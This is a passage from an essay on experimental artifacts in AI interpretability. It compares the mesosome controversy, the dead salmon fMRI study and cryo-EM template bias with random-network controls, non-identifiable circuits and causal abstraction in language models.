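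The problem was central to a 2013 dispute over a published structure of an HIV protein. Critics asked whether the pictures behind it contained any protein, and the original team defended the structure in a reply. Balanov and colleagues recommend using smooth templates without fine detail and making independent reconstructions from the same kind of data.

Software can introduce a similar bias earlier, when it searches large images for places that might contain a protein. *Structure from Noise* (2025), by Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory, distinguishes this selection bias from the effect of aligning images. Suppose the software compares patches of pure noise with a template and keeps the best-matching 1 percent. Their average match score is about 2.7 standard deviations above zero. Averaging these patches cancels the noise unrelated to the template, so the result looks like the template.

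Interpretability has rough equivalents of both biases, although neither paper discusses them. Training a direction until patching along it produces the expected answer is like aligning images to a template. Describing a latent from the passages where it is most active is more like keeping the best patches. Auto-interpretability scoring guards against the second bias by testing the description on new passages. The first bias is harder to rule out, because a direction may work on new examples even if its effect comes from the search.

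### The salmon in the scanner

The dead salmon experiment shows that running many tests can produce a false finding, even without a template. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned the fish for just under six minutes. They alternated photographs of people with periods of rest, and asked the salmon which emotion each person was feeling. For each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, they tested whether the signal was stronger during the photographs than during rest.

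They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. This gave a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so this threshold would produce about 130 false positives by chance. Requiring groups of three removes isolated false positives, but it helps less than it seems to, because the software had already blurred the images, so neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together.

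Bennett and colleagues then applied two standard corrections for multiple tests, and no active voxels remained, even when they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5 to 25 percent. All the major software packages offered such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In the journal *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 relevant studies from 2008 used them, and at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers did. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and a Scientific American blog post, *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

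*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with a randomised BERT model and 300 sentences from film reviews. In each layer, it tests many directions in the activations for correlation with whether the review is positive. Some correlations have p-values below 0.05, as about one in twenty should by chance. The paper calls this the easy case, since correcting for multiple tests would remove these false positives.

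Such a correction would not remove the above-chance score of a probe on the same random network, because the network does respond to text, unlike a dead fish shown photographs. The salmon is therefore a good model for findings that are indistinguishable from chance, but a poor one for findings that are well above chance but no better than those from an untrained network.

The difference between preparation and analysis is also less clear when the instrument has to be trained. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that measurement and inference are no longer separable in such instruments, because the training data and modelling choices become part of the measuring procedure. The argument concerns AI as a scientific instrument, not interpretability, but it fits SAEs well. The text used to train an SAE affects everything the researcher later sees through it, much as a fixative does. Unlike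 a fixative, however, an SAE leaves its subject undamaged, so a researcher who doubts the SAE can train another on exactly the same activations.

### Several explanations that fit

Microscopists disagreed for twenty years about whether mesosomes, pockets of folded membrane seen in bacteria, existed before fixation, but they could agree that the question had one right answer. An explanation of a network, however, is a simplified account of a large calculation, and several such accounts may fit equally well. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable when the evidence singles it out. This is a stricter requirement than getting the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) from every training run, since a method can give the same answer each time only because it always selects the same one of several that fit.

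*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a very small network to illustrate the problem. The network's input, X, is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher wants to find the circuit, the part of the network responsible for the behaviour. The usual test sets every unit outside the proposed circuit to zero and checks whether the output stays the same.

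| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, three of the four circuits are perfect. Two of these, A alone and B alone, tie for smallest, so size can't decide between them. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can select one over the other.

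Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 rules out the circuit with only B, because the network outputs 1 and that circuit would output 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. More generally, adding an intervention can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly but never enlarge it. A researcher who has only the ordinary inputs should report that either pathway is sufficient, without choosing between them.

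The example works because the interventions that would separate the circuits were already known. In a large network, a second pathway may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance where to look for it.

The paper distinguishes this problem from three others that people often group together as "fragility". The microscopy examples in the table are not from the paper.

| Failure | What goes wrong | In interpretability | In microscopy |
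|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample or the seed, or lacks a correction for many tests | A latent that appears with only one seed | A mesosome count based on too few cells |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Looking for one latent per concept when no single latent can isolate the concept | Correcting a compressed section by stretching it all by one factor |
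| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two circuits that each reproduce the output | Unfixed cells with few visible mesosomes, which might be absent or might have fractured out of sight |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measured quantity is not the one the claim is about | Reporting that a network computes a property because a probe can read it | Reporting folds counted in fixed cells as folds in living ones |

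More data and better statistics help with the first failure, and well-chosen blanks help with much of the last, but these remedies are not enough for non-identifiability. The paper traces non-identifiability to two sources that need different remedies. Probes, attribution maps and SAEs often leave too many explanations possible, which researchers can address by restricting the kinds of explanation they accept. When a network has several sufficient pathways, as in the example, researchers need more interventions.

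On this view, microscopists in 1974 had an identifiability problem over mesosomes, and frozen sections later resolved it much as forcing A to 1 separates the circuits. The two-unit example therefore does little to weaken the comparison with microscopy. The comparison is weaker if several explanations remain after every available test.

### Searching every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. They tried both of the field's main strategies, and neither gave a unique answer. When they found a circuit first and then interpreted it, several circuits could reproduce the behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. When they started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several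 algorithms matched the same network under intervention, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

Some of this variety may be harmless. For example, a network might output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its first hidden unit is 1 if at least one input is 1, its second is 1 if both are, and the output is the first minus the second. One researcher could describe this as two yes-or-no questions followed by a subtraction. Another could say that the network counts the inputs that are 1 and checks whether the count is one, because the two hidden units always add up to that count. Both descriptions are correct and compatible, just as the Golgi apparatus can be described as one organelle or a stack of sacs.

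Other cases are harder to reconcile. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues still had many incompatible circuits after keeping only those that were accurate and as small as possible. They also found multiple explanations for random networks. These networks are tiny, so a large language model may not have as many explanations for a given behaviour. But a large network has far more candidate explanations, too many for anyone to check.

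### Matching any algorithm to any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for concern in its study of causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher looks for an alignment map, a reversible way of rewriting a layer's activations so that one part corresponds to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then swaps that part between two inputs, converts the activation back and lets the network continue. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

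Most researchers permit only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is permitted, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
- Every layer has at least one possible activation that leads to each output.
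- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on every input having its own activation, which lets the map give each activation two labels, one for the algorithm's variable and one for everything else about the input. Swapping the first label between two inputs may give a combination that belongs to no input. The map must still convert this combination into some activation, and the map can be defined so that this activation makes the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

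*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this work as proof that the method can produce explanations for random networks. But the fifth assumption excludes random networks that can't do the task, so the evidence for those networks comes from experiments. In one experiment, the task for a small network was to determine whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. The score was over 80 percent with random weights and the most flexible map.

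The other main experiment used sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and uses it to choose the recipient. In Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, a flexible map matched this algorithm perfectly when the weights were random. It matched less well in the two smallest models after training, although neither had learned the task.

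Sutter and colleagues stress that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists. Such a map, which they describe as an extreme form of overfitting, may be impossible to learn from limited data or may fail on new inputs. Their experimental scores come from held-out examples, however, so the maps must have learned something that carried over to similar sentences. But even with the flexible map, one algorithm for the task with the two pairs scored only about 50 percent, perhaps because the map was still too simple.

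The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, which were also more informative in practice. In the 410-million-parameter model, their score rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Flexible maps also needed less complexity as training went on. How simple a working map can be may therefore be better evidence about a network than whether one exists, but there is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Allowing only linear maps amounts to assuming that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information is stored in other ways. The restriction also doesn't fully prevent artifacts, since Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in a block with random weights.

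### An artifact for one question

What counts as an artifact depends partly on what someone wants to know. *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, describes how the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen became interested in this while watching two synthetic biologists at a laboratory in Princeton spend months trying to convince reviewers that their main result was not an artifact. Dan-Cohen found no standard definition of the term and wrote one with the philosopher Carl Craver.

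The account has two parts. The causal part is that an artifact occurs when some other process disrupts the chain of causes that is supposed to run from the thing under study to the data. The pragmatic part is that the researcher's question determines which chain is the right one. Their example is an ultrasound image in which kidney stones appear as sparkles. The sparkles are artifacts to an anatomist, since kidneys contain nothing sparkly, but to a doctor they are useful evidence of something that scatters sound in a distinctive way. The diaphorin study used mesosomes as evidence in much the same way.

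Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, locates artifacts differently, in the conclusions researchers draw. For Feest, an experimental result is a conclusion inferred from data, and the inference depends on three conditions: the manipulation changed what it was meant to change, the measurement captured what it was meant to capture, and nothing else distorted the data. An artifact is the conclusion researchers draw when they wrongly believe these conditions hold. Feest treats the mesosome as a failure of measurement, because the micrographs were supposed to show the contents of the living cell but showed an effect of the treatment that the microscope required.

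Both accounts apply to a latent that Heap and colleagues found in a random network, which responded to "Stark" and had a description about people with authority. On Craver and Dan-Cohen's account, someone studying what networks learn should call the latent an artifact, because the chain they care about includes training, and this network was never trained. Someone studying how much of a text's structure survives random layers can treat the same latent as a result.

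On Feest's account, the latent is only data, and the inference drawn from it is what matters. We can soundly infer that the activations distinguish "Stark" from most other tokens. The inference that the network represents authority relies on a false assumption about the describing model, and the inference that a high score shows learning relies on a false assumption about untrained networks.

The two accounts lead to the same beliefs about the network, and Feest considers them compatible. Feest's account seems slightly more useful for interpretability, because it requires the researcher to write down the assumption that can be tested with a blank control.

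Feest adds a category of higher-order artifacts, which arise when the data are reliable but the hypothesis is too narrow for the subject. Asking which concept each latent represents may create such artifacts, because it assumes that every latent represents a concept, and a language model told to describe a latent will nearly always produce a description.

If artifacts depend on the question, researchers can avoid them by choosing a convenient question, but they must then make a correspondingly modest claim. Once the question is fixed, what was in the cell or the activations determines the answer. The abstract of WashU's planned talk *Experimental Artifacts and Scientific Realism* makes a related point against constructive empiricism, the view that science aims only at theories that fit what people can observe. It argues that this view cannot explain why scientists try so hard to avoid artifacts,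 because avoiding them is itself the attempt to make contact with reality.

### An easier specimen

Researchers who study neural networks are in several respects better off than microscopists were. They can copy the network, run it again on the same input, read every number in it and replace any part with random values. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers in other empirical sciences cannot do all this, and that many of the controls take little compute, some only a single run of the network or less.

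Reusing the same specimen makes comparisons much more precise. Higgins and Daneo-Moore could not fracture the same bacterium with and without a treatment, so they compared different groups. The share of cells with mesosomes was 11 percentage points higher after swirling in an ice bath than after direct freezing. With 50 cells in each group, that difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. Someone who changes one setting in a network can run the same thousand inputs with and without the change, so differences between specimens can't account for the result.

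Interpretability also has better blanks than microscopy. Fischer's blank, a peptone solution, differed from a cell in many ways, while a randomised network can have the same design, input and spread of weights as the trained one. Researchers can also randomise one layer and keep the rest, which has no counterpart in a cell.

These advantages depend on having the weights, which companies often keep private. They also help more with measurement than with interpretation. A microscopist who could read the position of every atom in a bacterium would know whether it contained mesosomes, because a fold of membrane is an arrangement of atoms. Researchers can already read every weight in an open model, but they still disagree about its features, because identifying a feature requires grouping the network's numbers, and their exact values do not determine how to group them.

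### Realists and pragmatists

Realists about features think there is a fact about how a trained network organises its computation and that research can find it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that complex AI systems are best studied like organisms, by identifying the working parts and how they act together. Their example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. An attribution map can show that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers studying the network's internal organisation found neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and predicts others like it.

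Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view and treats explanations as simplified models built to answer chosen questions. It accepts the realists' search for the true algorithm, but argues that they need evidence that singles it out. It also warns pragmatists to test usefulness against controls, because a steering vector can look useful when an unrelated vector of the same size would work just as well.

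CLIP's neurons are good evidence for both the realist and the pragmatist, since the explanation names parts of the network and also predicts its errors. The two disagree more sharply when two explanations make the same predictions for every intervention anyone could perform. In 1974, a realist about mesosomes could say that the answer was in the cell and a better microscope would reveal it, but a realist about features has no better view to hope for, because the weights are already fully visible. The pragmatist can fairly ask what further fact would make one explanation true and the other false.

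Realists could reply that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, but in the two-unit example the two simplest circuits were equally simple and both wrong. A better reply is to claim only what all the surviving explanations share. In the days-of-the-week example, that would be the plane both SAEs cover, not the directions of their latents. A pragmatist can accept that claim too, although it is less than most people mean when they say they have found a feature.
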